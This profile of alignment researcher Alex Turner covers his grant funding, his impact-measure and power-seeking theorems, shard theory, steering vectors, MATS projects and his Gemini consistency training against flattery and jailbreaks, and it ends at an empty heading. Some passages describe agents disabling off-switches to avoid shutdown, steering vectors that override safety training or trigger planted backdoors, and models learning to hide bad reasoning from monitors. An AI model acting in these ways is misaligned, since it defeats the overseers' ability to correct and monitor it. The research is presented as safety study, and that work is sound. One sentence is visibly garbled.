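# Alex Turner's path from grant-funded alignment research to Google DeepMind

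## How did Turner start in alignment research, and what did the first grants pay for?

Alex Turner is a computer scientist who works on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. This is hard because a system follows the goal its designers wrote down or trained into it, which rarely captures everything they wanted. For example, a robot rewarded only for carrying boxes across a room quickly has no reason to go around a vase in its path. Turner began working on alignment as a doctoral student at Oregon State University, partly funded by small grants, and joined Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, in November 2023. He left in 2026 over its contract with the Pentagon, and by November of that year he was listed as an independent researcher.

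The grants came from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which collects donations and passes them on to people working on risks to humanity's long-term future. It belongs to EA Funds, a group of funds tied to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out where money and effort do the most good. A handful of fund managers read the applications, vote, and publish their reasons. In the LTFF's *September 2020* grant report, the managers said they preferred individuals and small projects to large organisations because ordinary donors cannot easily give money to a single researcher, and because the big grantmaker Open Philanthropy was less active in grants that small. In a survey that year, some donors said they would prefer the money to go to established institutions.

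Turner's early work was between a job and freelancing, and can fairly be called semi-independent research. In this arrangement, the researcher chooses the direction and a grant pays part of the cost, while a university or other institution provides a post, an adviser or colleagues.

### Before the first grant

Turner started his PhD in autumn 2016. To work on AI safety, he needed a new adviser who would allow it, and he did not let the question of funding stop him from looking for one. A 2018 internship at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, gave him the courage to do this. He remembers thinking that he would rather be expelled than miss the internship. Prasad Tadepalli, a computer scientist at Oregon State, then supervised his thesis.

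Turner did much of his training outside the university. He worked through mathematics textbooks and posted reviews of them on LessWrong, a public forum that hosted much of the early discussion of alignment. He also asked readers what to study next and shared his own research ideas early to get criticism.

Turner's first substantial idea, in the summer of 2018, was an impact measure called attainable utility preservation (AUP). An impact measure is a formula that scores how much an AI's action changes things, so that a designer can penalise large unintended effects. AUP penalises an action for changing how well the agent could achieve a set of other goals. Turner published it that September. By the following spring he had also collaborated on impact measures with the safety team at DeepMind, which hired him more than four years later.

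Turner had invented AUP and had his first contact with DeepMind before the LTFF gave him any money.

### The 2019 grant

In the first quarter of 2019, the Long-Term Future Fund took applications for about a month, received an unexpected donation of roughly $715,000, and reopened for another two weeks. Its *April 2019* (2019) report lists 21 grantees and a total of $875,150. Turner's $30,000 was the median grant, and five other people received the same amount. Turner was finishing a degree under an adviser, while three of those five were doing independent research on basic concepts in AI safety. The fund expected researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, to judge the quality of that independent research.

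Turner applied as a third-year student supported by a graduate teaching assistantship. He asked for one or more terms of funding, starting with the spring term on 1 April, so that he could focus more on alignment. He planned to write his thesis on "mild optimization and corrigibility", two items on MIRI's research agenda. Mild optimisation means getting an AI to pursue a goal without pushing it to extremes, and a corrigible AI is one that lets people correct it or switch it off. Turner explained his existing work using the paperclip maximiser, a common example in the field of an imagined AI that turns everything within reach into paperclips, and the question of what equation would make it stop at a few thousand.

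The stated aims were to produce publishable material for the thesis and to allow time to understand several parts of the alignment problem properly. The fund's write-up does not specify how many terms the $30,000 covered. The money came with few conditions. Grantees had to spend it legally and, "in some fashion", on the project they had applied with.

Oliver Habryka, the fund manager who wrote up the grant for the Long-Term Future Fund, justified it almost entirely by how Turner worked. He liked that Turner wrote reviews of textbooks, asked publicly for advice, and started on open sub-problems long before finishing the reading that people usually treat as a prerequisite. He also noted that Turner wrote clearly, sought feedback early, and had made a set of novel contributions quite quickly. Habryka wanted many more people to approach alignment this way.

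Habryka thought work on impact measures was "very unlikely to result in much concrete progress" on the core problems, and various other researchers had told him the same. He worried that it could draw attention away from better approaches and bring some dubious philosophical assumptions into the field. But other researchers whose judgement he trusted were excited about the work, and without them he thought he would not have recommended the grant, or at least not one so large. He asked readers to take the grant as an endorsement of Turner's process and not of the research direction.

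Funding on this basis has some merit, because a manager who pays only for ideas he already believes in is unlikely to discover that he was wrong about the others. But the decision relied heavily on endorsements that outsiders can't check, since Habryka did not name the people or give their arguments. He also said he lacked the time to build a view of the field detailed enough to rely on.

Turner's process may also have looked better from outside than it felt to him. At the end of his doctorate in 2022, he listed his own mistakes, and several were closely related to habits that Habryka had praised. He had studied analysis and topology partly because he felt he owed it to better-read researchers to catch up with them. He had worried about upvotes and about leaving any post open to attack. When a high-status person wrote something confusing, he tended to assume that he was misreading it. In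 2019 Daniel Filan, a researcher at CHAI, suggested that he put together a picture of the whole alignment problem, but Turner felt unready and stuck to work with well-defined boundaries, where he could quickly prove new theorems. The list doesn't refute Habryka, who was judging a public record that was impressive for a student, but it does suggest that a funder who backs a way of working sees only part of it.

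### The argument over impact measures

Turner responded to Habryka's doubts by quoting the sceptical paragraphs in a question on LessWrong. He asked what intuitions and facts lay behind the pessimism, and promised to push back only for clarification. He saw at least two ways the pessimists could be right. Impact might be impossible to measure properly, or measuring it might not help much.

He then gave himself five minutes by the clock and wrote down every reason for pessimism he could think of that he either agreed with or thought an intelligent critic might reasonably raise. Most of them were about usefulness:

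- A solution to impact measurement probably would not show anyone how to give an AI good values.
- Safety measures cost computing power, programming time and training time, and developers under competitive pressure have an incentive to cut them.
- It may be much harder to get useful work out of a low-impact agent.
- The measure may miss dangerous actions if the system cannot predict consequences about as well as a person can.

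The bleakest item on the list was a world in which people know how to build powerful AI but not how to align it. An impact measure would probably be needed most in that world. The measure has a setting for how aggressively the agent may act, and everyone running such an agent would have to keep it low until humanity reached a safer position. If even one person set it too high or discarded the measure, the result would be catastrophic for everyone.

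Turner also included an objection from Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, who thought that things would most likely go wrong gradually. AI would make the world change faster and faster, and people would understand less of what was going on and come to depend on AI to make any progress. If that ended in a catastrophe, Christiano thought, the cause would probably not be an AI that was supposed to have a small impact and had a large one. He also found it hard to say what "low impact" would mean for an AI whose purpose is to help people through rapid change. He allowed for one situation in which low impact is the right goal, where people have the technology to transform the world, have all agreed not to use it, and mainly fear doing so by accident, but he considered that situation quite unlikely.

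This seems to me-free observers of the exchange the hardest of the objections to meet with a better formula.

Of all these objections, Christiano's is the hardest to meet with a better formula. A better measure might take less compute or miss fewer dangerous actions, but it would still protect against sudden accidents, when the main danger is slow ones.

### The later grants

The fund gave Turner money three more times before the end of 2022.

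| Date | Amount | Stated purpose | Turner's position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spring 2019 | $30,000 | Thesis on mild optimisation and corrigibility | Third-year PhD student |
| January 2020 | $30,000 | When and why proposed AI designs seek power over their environment | PhD student |
| Spring 2021 | $30,000 | Formalising the side-effect avoidance problem | PhD student |
| 2022 | $31,500 | Twelve-month supplement to a CHAI fellowship stipend | Research fellow at CHAI |

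The grants total $121,500. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists the last three but leaves out the first. The managers made the second grant in January 2020, outside their regular schedule, and did not report it until September.

The January 2020 grant covered Turner's living expenses and tuition while he continued his research at Oregon State. Habryka wrote in the Long-Term Future Fund report that he was still sceptical of impact measures, but had become substantially more open to insights from that direction and more confident that Turner knew where the philosophical problems lay. Several people had told him that Turner's work had influenced their thinking. He also praised "Reframing Impact", a series of posts in which Turner explained his ideas for a wider audience, because researchers often leave their results in a form that nobody else can easily use. He argued that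 a promising approach is more valuable to fund at the margin when many people doubt it, since fewer others will pursue it if the grantee stops.

Adam Gleave, another of the fund's managers, estimated what a grant like this buys in the Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) report, when discussing a different student. He guessed that an extra $20,000 a year gives a doctoral student two to eight more productive hours a week, at a cost of $50 to $200 an hour. He would be very excited to pay $50 an hour for a typical junior safety researcher's time, but leaned against paying $200. Relief from teaching ought to do better than a plain top-up, because the student also gets back the hours spent teaching. In the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2020* (2020) round, which did not include Turner, the fund gave $10,000 to Vincent Luczkow, a master's student in Montreal, partly to spare him a teaching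 job while he worked on minimising impact.

Gleave was less sure that such money changes careers. He wrote that people already in a PhD programme are likely to stay in the field anyway, and that most talented researchers find doctoral funding elsewhere. Turner fits that description fairly well. He had a salary, an adviser and a published idea before the first grant, so the early money most likely let him spend more hours on research sooner. Gleave also set a higher bar for long-term independent research because he thought it hard to be productive in isolation, a worry that applies less to a student in a department.

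Habryka wrote in the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) report that he had not looked into the 2021 renewal in much additional detail, having already evaluated two applications from Turner. He noted that Turner had kept producing research that seemed good and had helped other promising people get oriented in alignment, and then mostly quoted his own earlier reasoning. The 2022 funding supported Turner in Berkeley, where he took up a postdoctoral fellowship at CHAI after finishing his PhD. As before, an institution provided the post and the LTFF added to the pay.

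Habryka reviewed the whole series of grants in his part of the report by Bergal and colleagues, where he recommended a larger one. He still disagreed "pretty strongly" with the directions Turner kept choosing, but he thought the grants to Turner were probably among the best the fund had made in recent years, because Turner had found more of interest than Habryka expected in an approach Habryka had often thought fruitless. He argued that it is more important to reward someone who shows a funder to be partly wrong than someone whose results the funder could have predicted. As a fund manager, Habryka was judging grants he had largely recommended himself, and he said he had no room to explain in depth how the research had changed his mind.

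## What did the impact-measure and power-seeking research find, and how has it held up?

Turner's doctoral research consists of his impact measure, AUP, and a set of theorems about why so many different goals give an agent a reason to gather power. The theorems grew out of a puzzle in the AUP work. Turner posted the first full tests of AUP in February 2019, before he received any money from the Long-Term Future Fund, and that paper's acknowledgements list other funders. The fund appears in the acknowledgements of the two papers that followed.

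### How AUP works

Turner's impact measure compares what the agent is able to do, whereas earlier measures mostly compared states of the world. He reasoned that a bomb matters because it ruins people's lives, and that the same explosion in an empty desert would hardly count as an impact.

The setting is a Markov decision process, a model in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions and collects rewards along the way. AUP has four steps:

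1. The designer gives the agent a task reward, R, which probably leaves things out.
2. The designer adds some auxiliary goals, which can be random. For each one the agent learns a value Q(s, a), which is how well it could do on that goal in the long run if it took action a in state s.
3. For each action, the agent compares these values with the ones it would have if it did nothing, and adds up the differences. This is the penalty.
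4. The agent divides the penalty by a scale, multiplies it by a strictness setting λ, and subtracts the result from the task reward.

In symbols, as Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, define it:

Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Q(s, a) − Q(s, nothing)|, summed over the auxiliary goals

Adjusted reward(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

The scale is usually the sum of the Q-values for doing nothing.

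In a made-up example, a robot gets a reward of 1 for crossing a room by the short route, which goes through a vase, and 0.9 for walking around the vase. The robot has three auxiliary goals, and λ is 0.67, the default in the experiments. For simplicity, each route counts as one action.

| Action | Goal 1 | Goal 2 | Goal 3 | Penalty | Task reward | Adjusted reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
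| Do nothing | 10 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Go through the vase | 0 | 6 | 5 | 11 | 1 | 0.63 |
| Go round | 10 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.87 |

The scale is 10 + 6 + 4 = 20, so the penalty for breaking the vase is 0.67 × 11/20, or about 0.37. The robot goes around the vase, although nobody specified that vases matter. The hope is that an agent that stays able to pursue many arbitrary goals will also stay able to pursue the right one, once its designers work out what that is.

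Gains in ability count against the agent as well as losses, because otherwise the agent could avoid shutdown without penalty. An agent that is about to be switched off can't pursue any goal afterwards, so avoiding shutdown raises its abilities compared with doing nothing.

The simple comparison can greatly understate the effect of disabling an off-switch, though. Suppose the only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on, and each step's reward counts for 0.996 times as much as the one before. The agent will shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps. If it disables the switch now, its value for the goal is 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250. If it does nothing now, the value is still 249, because it can disable the switch on the next step. The penalty is therefore 1, whereas a comparison with actual shutdown would give 250. Simulating several steps of inaction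 after each option and comparing the results fixes this, but it requires a model of the world.

### The gridworld tests

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five tiny grids, each with one possible side effect, and gave the agent 30 random auxiliary goals. They compared AUP with standard Q-learning, which learns only to maximise the task reward, and with relative reachability, an earlier measure by Victoria Krakovna and colleagues that penalises an agent for making states harder to reach. They also changed one design choice at a time.

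| Agent | Wedging a crate in a corner | Bumping into a person | Disabling the off-switch | Rescuing a vase, then putting it back on the belt | Blocking a pallet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AUP | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Ordinary Q-learning | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP without a world model | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
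| AUP, counting only losses | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, compared with the starting state | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP, compared with never having acted | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |

The strangest failures happen on the conveyor belt, where the agent earns its reward for saving a vase from falling off the end, then puts it back on the belt to fall because the vase would have broken if the agent had never acted. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that step removes this incentive.

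Only the full version of AUP passed all five tests, but it had a perfect model of its world and planned nine steps ahead. Turner and his co-authors also expected relative reachability to pass all five with the same design choices. The experiment is therefore good evidence for those choices, and weaker evidence that attainable utility is the right thing to measure. It did show that random goals provide useful information when measuring attainable utility, and five of them were enough in the crate level.

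Comparing afresh at every step can penalise an agent for preventing harm it has set in motion. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent opens the front door to go out, and the wind will blow in and break a vase unless the agent closes the door. AUP penalises closing it because that changes the outcome compared with doing nothing. When Daniel Filan raised this problem in a 2021 interview on his podcast AXRP, Turner said he didn't have a clean fix. The formula doesn't distinguish between the wind and a person reacting to what the agent did, and an agent should leave the person's reaction alone.

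### Scaling up to SafeLife

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli moved from grids with dozens of states to SafeLife, which has billions. SafeLife is a game built on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. The agent earns reward for creating grey cells or removing red ones. The fragile green patterns around the level don't affect the reward. The researchers scored side effects by how far the green cells ended up from where they would have been without the agent.

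The agent first wandered at random for 100,000 steps, and the researchers trained a small network to compress each screen it saw into a single number. They used that number as the only auxiliary reward because a fully random goal would be too hard to learn in a world of this size. The agent spent a million steps learning to pursue this reward, then usually 3.9 million learning the real task with the penalty switched on. The main baseline was PPO, a standard learning algorithm, with no penalty.

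| Task | AUP's side effects, compared with PPO | AUP's reward, compared with PPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Create grey cells | 27.8% | Higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Create grey cells among more green ones | 63% | Lower |
| Create grey cells while yellow ones appear at random | 39% | 111% |

The result in the last row is the most impressive because that task's world changes by itself. A cruder baseline, which penalised every cell that differed from its starting state, usually earned no reward on that task. But on two of the three static tasks, it caused fewer side effects than AUP, though it earned less reward.

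The main result was that a single randomly generated goal was enough to reduce side effects, but the network that produced the goal had learned regularities from real screens. When the researchers replaced it with a truly random projection of the screen, side effects fell by 48% on the last task and only slightly on the others. Using four or eight goals gave worse results, although more goals had helped in the grids, and the researchers had no explanation. A much higher λ made the agent stop moving. The researchers tested each agent on the levels it had trained on, so the main comparison is little evidence of how the agents would behave on unfamiliar ones.

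### Why optimal agents tend to seek power

Turner did not know why preserving random abilities should protect things that people care about. He told AXRP that he began studying very small decision processes to find out, and realised that the answer was also relevant to instrumental convergence. This is the idea that many different final goals require the same intermediate steps, such as staying alive and gaining resources. Until then the case for it had been mainly informal, and sceptics suspected that people were projecting human drives onto machines.

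Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the average ability to achieve a range of goals. They posted the first version in 2019, and NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, accepted the paper in 2021. The formula is:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average, over reward functions, of [V(s) − R(s)]

V(s) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from state s, with later rewards discounted by γ at each step. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the current state, because the agent gets that whatever it does. The fraction in front keeps the number from growing without limit as the agent becomes more far-sighted.

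Suppose the reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent in a dead end collects the same reward forever, which averages 1/2, so its POWER is 1/2. If the agent can choose between two dead ends, it takes the better one, and the better of two draws averages 2/3. With three dead ends to choose from, the average is 3/4.

Suppose the agent is at a fork where the left path leads to one end state and the right path leads to a choice of three. If the four rewards are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, each end state has a one in four chance of being the best. Going right is therefore optimal three times in four for an agent that cares only about where it ends up. An agent that cared only about the next state would go left half the time.

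The symmetry argument gets a similar result without assuming any particular distribution. Any four different rewards can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways. The highest reward is on the left in 6 of them and on the right in 18. In general, if the options on one side contain a copy of the options on the other, every reward function that favours the smaller side has a partner that favours the larger side, found by swapping rewards between states. So at most half of the possible assignments can favour the smaller side.

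Staying on usually lets an agent reach many end states that shutdown would rule out, so the theorem implies that for most reward functions, an agent maximising its long-run average reward will avoid shutdown. In Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions make it optimal not to walk into the nearest ghost, even though few of them resemble the game's actual score.

The result applies only when the world has finitely many states and the agent sees all of it and acts optimally. The environment must also have the right symmetries, which irregular randomness can break. "Most" is counted by giving every shuffling of the rewards equal weight. Turner and colleagues point out that designers don't choose rewards this way, because they are trying to write good ones. The theorem is a reason for worry only to the extent that good rewards are hard to find.

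Seeking POWER is also not always optimal. In one small environment in the appendix, one move leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and another to a state with POWER 2/3, but the first move is optimal for only a third of reward functions. Turner gives the example of a person who can teleport anywhere on Earth except one place. An upgrade that adds the last place would increase the person's power, but for nearly every destination it is quicker to teleport straight there than to get the upgrade first.

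### Dropping the assumption of optimality

Because real agents are rarely optimal, Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, replaced optimality with a looser condition. A decision-maker is retargetable if changing its settings, for instance by swapping which outcomes get which rewards, can switch its choice from one set of outcomes to another. Agents that maximise reward meet this condition, as do some that learn by trial and error, but an agent that always picks the same action does not.

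The new theorem also gives a minimum strength for the tendency. If each setting that leads to the small set of outcomes has n distinct variants that lead to the large one, then at least n times as many settings lead to the large set as to the small one. At the fork above, n is 3. The earlier theorem guaranteed only that at least as many settings lead to the large set as to the small one.

Turner and Tadepalli used the video game Montezuma's Revenge as an example. DQN, an early deep-learning algorithm, never learned to leave the first room, so no choice of reward could send it elsewhere. An algorithm that explored better could be sent to many different places by changing the reward. They speculated that training methods become more retargetable in this way as they improve, and that sufficiently advanced ones would therefore tend to produce agents that seek power. This is a plausible reading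 of what makes a training method useful, but they offered no experiment with trained agents to support it.

These papers became chapters of Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), along with a paper that treats side effects as a game in which a person tells the AI its real goal only later. The dissertation's subjects quite closely match the stated purposes of the 2020 and 2021 grants. Its introduction is bolder than the papers. In it, Turner estimated a roughly 70% chance that unaligned AI would wipe out humanity within fifty years unless the field changed course, whereas the 2021 paper had warned that its results did not prove that superintelligent agents would seek power.

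### What Turner thinks of it now

Turner gave up on AUP's larger ambition first. By his 2021 interview on AXRP, he had two main reasons. One, from his 2019 list of objections, was that someone would set the allowed impact too high, which competition between companies made more likely. The other was that AUP does nothing about an AI that ends up with a different goal from the one its designers specified.

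He was blunter when he finished his doctorate in 2022, calling AUP "pointless" for aligning AGI (AI with general abilities at or above the human level) and writing that he should have stopped working on both impact measures and power-seeking much earlier. He suspected that he had been clinging to hope before. He also admitted that his new way of thinking about alignment had not given him any specific objection to the older approaches, so the reasons he gave in 2021 are the better argument against AUP.

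By 2024 he had another reason, which was that AI had not developed as he expected. He had imagined agents that learned by trial and error in simulated worlds and took their instructions too literally. A robot that runs on a language model probably understands that "clean the room" does not mean "break the vases". Turner thought AUP might still help make such agents check with people before doing something drastic, but that asking them to check might work just as well. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) has since adapted the AUP penalty for language-model agents, which suggests the idea has some use outside the grids.

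Turner is more troubled by the theorems. In 2024 he wrote that he sometimes fantasised about retracting the 2021 paper, so that it would stop misleading people into thinking that optimal policies are a practical guide to what training produces. He objects that the paper treats reward as the agent's goal. In actual training, reward is a signal that adjusts a network, and the trained network may pursue something else. So you can't work out how many training runs would produce a power-seeking agent by counting the reward functions for which seeking power is optimal.

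I think this objection is right about the 2021 paper and only partly right about its successor.

The retargetability theorem describes how behaviour changes when the reward changes, so it does not assume that the agent wants reward. A footnote in the paper already makes Turner's point. However, the theorem weights every reward setting equally, and it applies to real systems only if their training is retargetable in the relevant way.

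Turner still defends much of this work. In 2019 he didn't know whether instrumental convergence could be proved at all, and he now considers that question settled. He is proud of the 281 theorems in his thesis and of the NeurIPS spotlights for the SafeLife paper and the 2021 power-seeking paper, a distinction given to a small share of accepted papers. The spotlights show that reviewers thought the work was good machine learning research, but not that it makes AI safer, which is what the Long-Term Future Fund was paying for.

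### What others have made of the theorems

Researchers still rely on the 2021 paper. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a preprint on how AI systems treat human override, uses it as a central formal result, alongside Krakovna and Janos Kramar's 2023 extension of the result from optimal policies to learned goals. The preprint also cites Turner's warning about reward and leaves open whether trained frontier systems represent shutdown as undesirable. If people use the 2021 paper at all, this is roughly how Turner would want them to use it.

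The most direct criticism comes from philosophy. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) accepts that power would help with many goals, but argues that the case for catastrophe also requires agents to actually pursue power, and to pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. He gives the example of money, which would help with many of his own goals, but which he would not rob a bank to get, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He concludes that neither the informal arguments nor the theorems establish the stronger claim.

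This gap is real, because the theorems compare options by how many goals favour them and include harm to others only if the reward function does. Turner and colleagues said they did not yet understand when agents that seek POWER would disempower others. Thorstad is less convincing when he argues that modern systems would have the necessary scruples. Part of his evidence is that GPT-4o, an older chatbot, said it would not give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, but what a chatbot says about an imaginary case is weak evidence of what a capable agent would do.

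*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) takes a middle position, finding an "important kernel of truth" in instrumental convergence and trying to state it more generally than the theorems do. Its main qualification is that such results are more likely to predict what future agents do if those agents have a chance at absolute or nearly absolute power. If that is correct, how much the theorems matter depends partly on how much control people give AI systems, which theorems about reward functions can't determine.

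## How did Turner get to Google DeepMind, and why did it end?

Turner began his fellowship in 2022 at CHAI, where he had interned for several summers. He had lost faith in much of his doctoral research, and he spent most of the year on a new account of what training does to an agent.

### Shard theory

Early in 2022 Turner and Quintin Pope, another alignment researcher, decided that the usual arguments about AI risk start in the wrong place. People making those arguments ask what an AI's goal will be and then work out what a capable agent would do to achieve it, but Turner and Pope saw no good reason to expect one fixed goal. Their alternative, shard theory, holds that training gives an agent many goals, and that different situations activate different ones.

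According to the theory, a trained network computes concepts on the way to a decision, such as whether a sentence is about cars. Parts of the network, which Turner and Pope call shards, learn to influence decisions when particular concepts are active. The agent's behaviour is the combined effect of the shards active at the time.

Turner gives the example of predicting how someone will behave on seeing their mother again. You would ask how the last visit went, whether the person is shy, and whether they are tired, rather than calculate the best action for some lifelong goal. He thinks the theory also explains why people care more about those they can see. The relevant circuits formed mostly when other people were present, so they respond most strongly then.

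If this is right, designers may not need to get an AI's goals exactly right. An agent that pursues a single slightly wrong goal to the extreme could be disastrous, but an agent with many goals might give human welfare real weight even if some of its other goals were bad. The difficulty is that as such an agent becomes more capable and has to settle conflicts among its goals, a weak concern for people might lose out.

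In October 2024 Turner still thought shard theory was broadly correct, but he wished he had listed its claims as propositions, which would have been easier to criticise. He also wished he had called it a "frame", because the word "theory" confused people. He found it harder to identify a chatbot's shards than those of a person or a maze-solving agent. These are large gaps, because a theory makes few testable predictions about a system in which its parts haven't been identified.

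Turner switched to experiments at the end of 2022 and later gave three reasons. AI was moving quickly and he wanted to make a concrete difference. He was tired of arguing with people on LessWrong. Andrew Critch, another alignment researcher, had also persuaded him that such arguments achieve little. As Turner remembers it, Critch told him to do something other people didn't know how to do, and to explain the theory when they asked how he had done it.

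### The 2023 grants

The Long-Term Future Fund paid for the change of direction with a $220,000 stipend for a year of research on shard theory and the inner workings of agents trained by trial and error. That was nearly twice as much as its four earlier grants to Turner combined. The fund also gave $115,411 for a team project and $30,000 for office space in 2023.

The same grantmakers later summarised the stipend in the AI Risk Mitigation Fund's *Alexander Turner*. They conceded that the amount was on the high side for them, but justified it by the quality of Turner's earlier work and what he could earn in the private sector. Google DeepMind hired him before the end of the year, so they were right that industry wanted him. But they wrote at least part of the summary with hindsight. It dates the award to 1 January 2023, yet its list of Turner's past achievements includes steering language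 models, which he worked on during the year the stipend covered.

It is unclear how the stipend fitted with Turner's other posts. His CHAI fellowship ran into 2023, and he started at DeepMind that November. If the stipend year began on the award date, up to two months of it remained when he joined DeepMind, but payments may have started on a different date. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund describes Turner as an independent researcher and mentions neither employer. The grant's cost per month of research depends on whether he drew all of it.

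### Steering vectors

Turner's first experiments used a small network that other researchers had trained to guide a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner, so heading for the corner and heading for the cheese earned the same reward. When the cheese was somewhere else, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Shard theory predicts this sort of mixture, and Turner and his collaborators looked for the separate goals inside the network.

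In January 2023, Turner tried his first idea for interpreting the network, a simple subtraction. A network turns its input into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them from layer to layer. He recorded the activations at one layer for a maze with cheese and for the same maze without it. The difference between them is the "cheese vector". When he subtracted this vector from the activations while the network was running, the mouse mostly behaved as if the cheese were not there.

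The team also found places in the middle of the network that tracked where the cheese was. By setting a single activation there to +5.5, they could often send the mouse to a location they chose. This is fairly good evidence that the network had a cheese-seeking part that could be adjusted separately from the rest. It is weaker evidence for shard theory in general, because the training made two goals indistinguishable, and it would be surprising if the network had learned only the intended one.

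Turner had seen the cheese vector work on only a few mazes when he wrote down a 60% chance that the technique would be a big deal for language models. He and a team of junior researchers then tried it on GPT-2-XL, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Their method, Activation Addition, has four steps:

1. Choose two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate".
2. Run the model on each and record the activations at a chosen layer.
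3. Subtract one set from the other to get the steering vector.
4. Run the model on the prompt of interest and add the vector, multiplied by a strength c, at the same layer.

In symbols, the new activations are:

h′ = h + c × (h(Love) − h(Hate))

Suppose each word produced only two numbers, (3, 1) for "Love" and (1, 2) for "Hate". The steering vector would be the difference, (2, −1). At a strength of 5, the researchers would add (10, −5) to the activations for their prompt and let the model continue. The real lists have 1,600 numbers, and they don't need to know what each one means.

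Steering towards love in this way makes the model continue an angry sentence affectionately. The method needs only one pair of prompts and no further training, so a researcher can try many ideas in an afternoon. In later tests on two newer model families, OPT and LLaMA-3, the team reported the best results to date at turning negative text positive and making output less toxic. The models did about as well as before on unrelated tasks.

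Dozens of papers built on this work in 2023 and 2024. Turner's mentor profile at MATS, the training programme where he supervised the work, credits it with introducing "steering vectors". Turner himself says that he popularised them and that Subramani and colleagues coined the term in 2022. They found their vectors through optimisation, and Turner showed that simple subtraction was enough.

### Mentoring at MATS

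MATS pairs junior alignment researchers with established ones for a few months at a time. Turner has mentored there since the winter of 2023, and his group is called Team Shard. Its early projects were the maze study and the work on GPT-2-XL. The next group improved the steering method on Llama 2 by averaging the differences over many pairs of examples, which makes the steering vector depend less on the wording of any one pair.

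In a later project, researchers looked for steering vectors without specifying a behaviour in advance. They searched for small changes to an early layer that would cause the largest changes in later layers. From a single prompt, they found vectors that overrode a model's safety training and others that triggered hidden behaviours deliberately trained into a model. This method could help an auditor who doesn't know what to look for.

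Two other projects dealt with removing dangerous knowledge from neural networks. In gradient routing, developers control which parts of the network each piece of training data can change. They could, for example, confine what the network learns about virology to one region and then delete that region. The method worked even when they labelled only some of the relevant data.

The other project addressed a weakness in existing "unlearning" methods, which mostly suppress knowledge that a little retraining can bring back. The researchers first suppressed the knowledge, then trained a new, randomly initialised network to imitate the result. The new network was much harder to retrain in the unwanted skill. Training a second network takes computing power, but AI companies often do this anyway to make a model smaller and cheaper.

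In summer 2025 the group studied chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Many researchers hope to catch a misbehaving AI by reading this reasoning, and worry that penalising bad reasoning would teach the AI to hide it. The group found that a model can learn to hide bad reasoning even when training penalises only bad answers. A model that learns to write safe-looking answers may start to write safe-looking reasoning too. Training can also reward safe-looking reasoning directly, because such reasoning makes a safe-looking answer more likely. The group's two remedies made the reasoning easier to monitor, with little or no loss of performance in two of the three settings they tried.

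### Research at DeepMind

Turner joined DeepMind's scalable alignment team in the San Francisco Bay Area as a research scientist in November 2023. DeepMind's reasons for hiring him are not public, though he had worked with its safety team years earlier and had just published the steering results.

At DeepMind, Turner and Mark Kurzeja tested whether steering could raise the benchmark scores of Gemini, Google's main AI model. They trained their vectors on pairs of better and worse answers, which takes more compute than subtraction. On an early version of Gemini 1.5, this raised scores by more than 10% on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Google then updated the model, and the new version responded much better to written instructions. Steering no longer worked better than those instructions, so the team stopped.

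Turner's next large project, from November 2024 to September 2025, was consistency training. It targets two common failures in models, agreeing with whatever the user seems to believe and answering a harmful request because it is wrapped in misleading text (a jailbreak). A model usually behaves well without the extra text, so the researchers trained it to behave the same way when the text is present.

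For example, the clean prompt might ask what 2 + 2 is and offer the answers 4 and 5. The wrapped prompt adds that a maths expert usually picks 5. The researchers tried two ways to make the model treat both prompts alike:

- **Matching the answers.** The model answers the clean prompt, and the researchers train it to give that answer to the wrapped one. Chua and colleagues had developed this method earlier.
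- **Matching the activations.** The researchers penalise the squared difference between the model's activations on the two prompts, over the words that the prompts share. This was the team's own method.

Developers usually train a model on a fixed set of good answers. The set is outdated if the rules have changed since it was written or if an older, weaker model wrote it. Consistency training avoids this by having the current model write new answers.

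The two methods reduced flattery by about the same amount. Both also helped against jailbreaks, but the older method, matching the answers, worked better. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, it cut the success rate of one set of attacks from 67.8% to 2.9%. Neither method can correct a model that gets the clean prompt wrong, because the model learns from its own answer to that prompt.

### The Pentagon agreement

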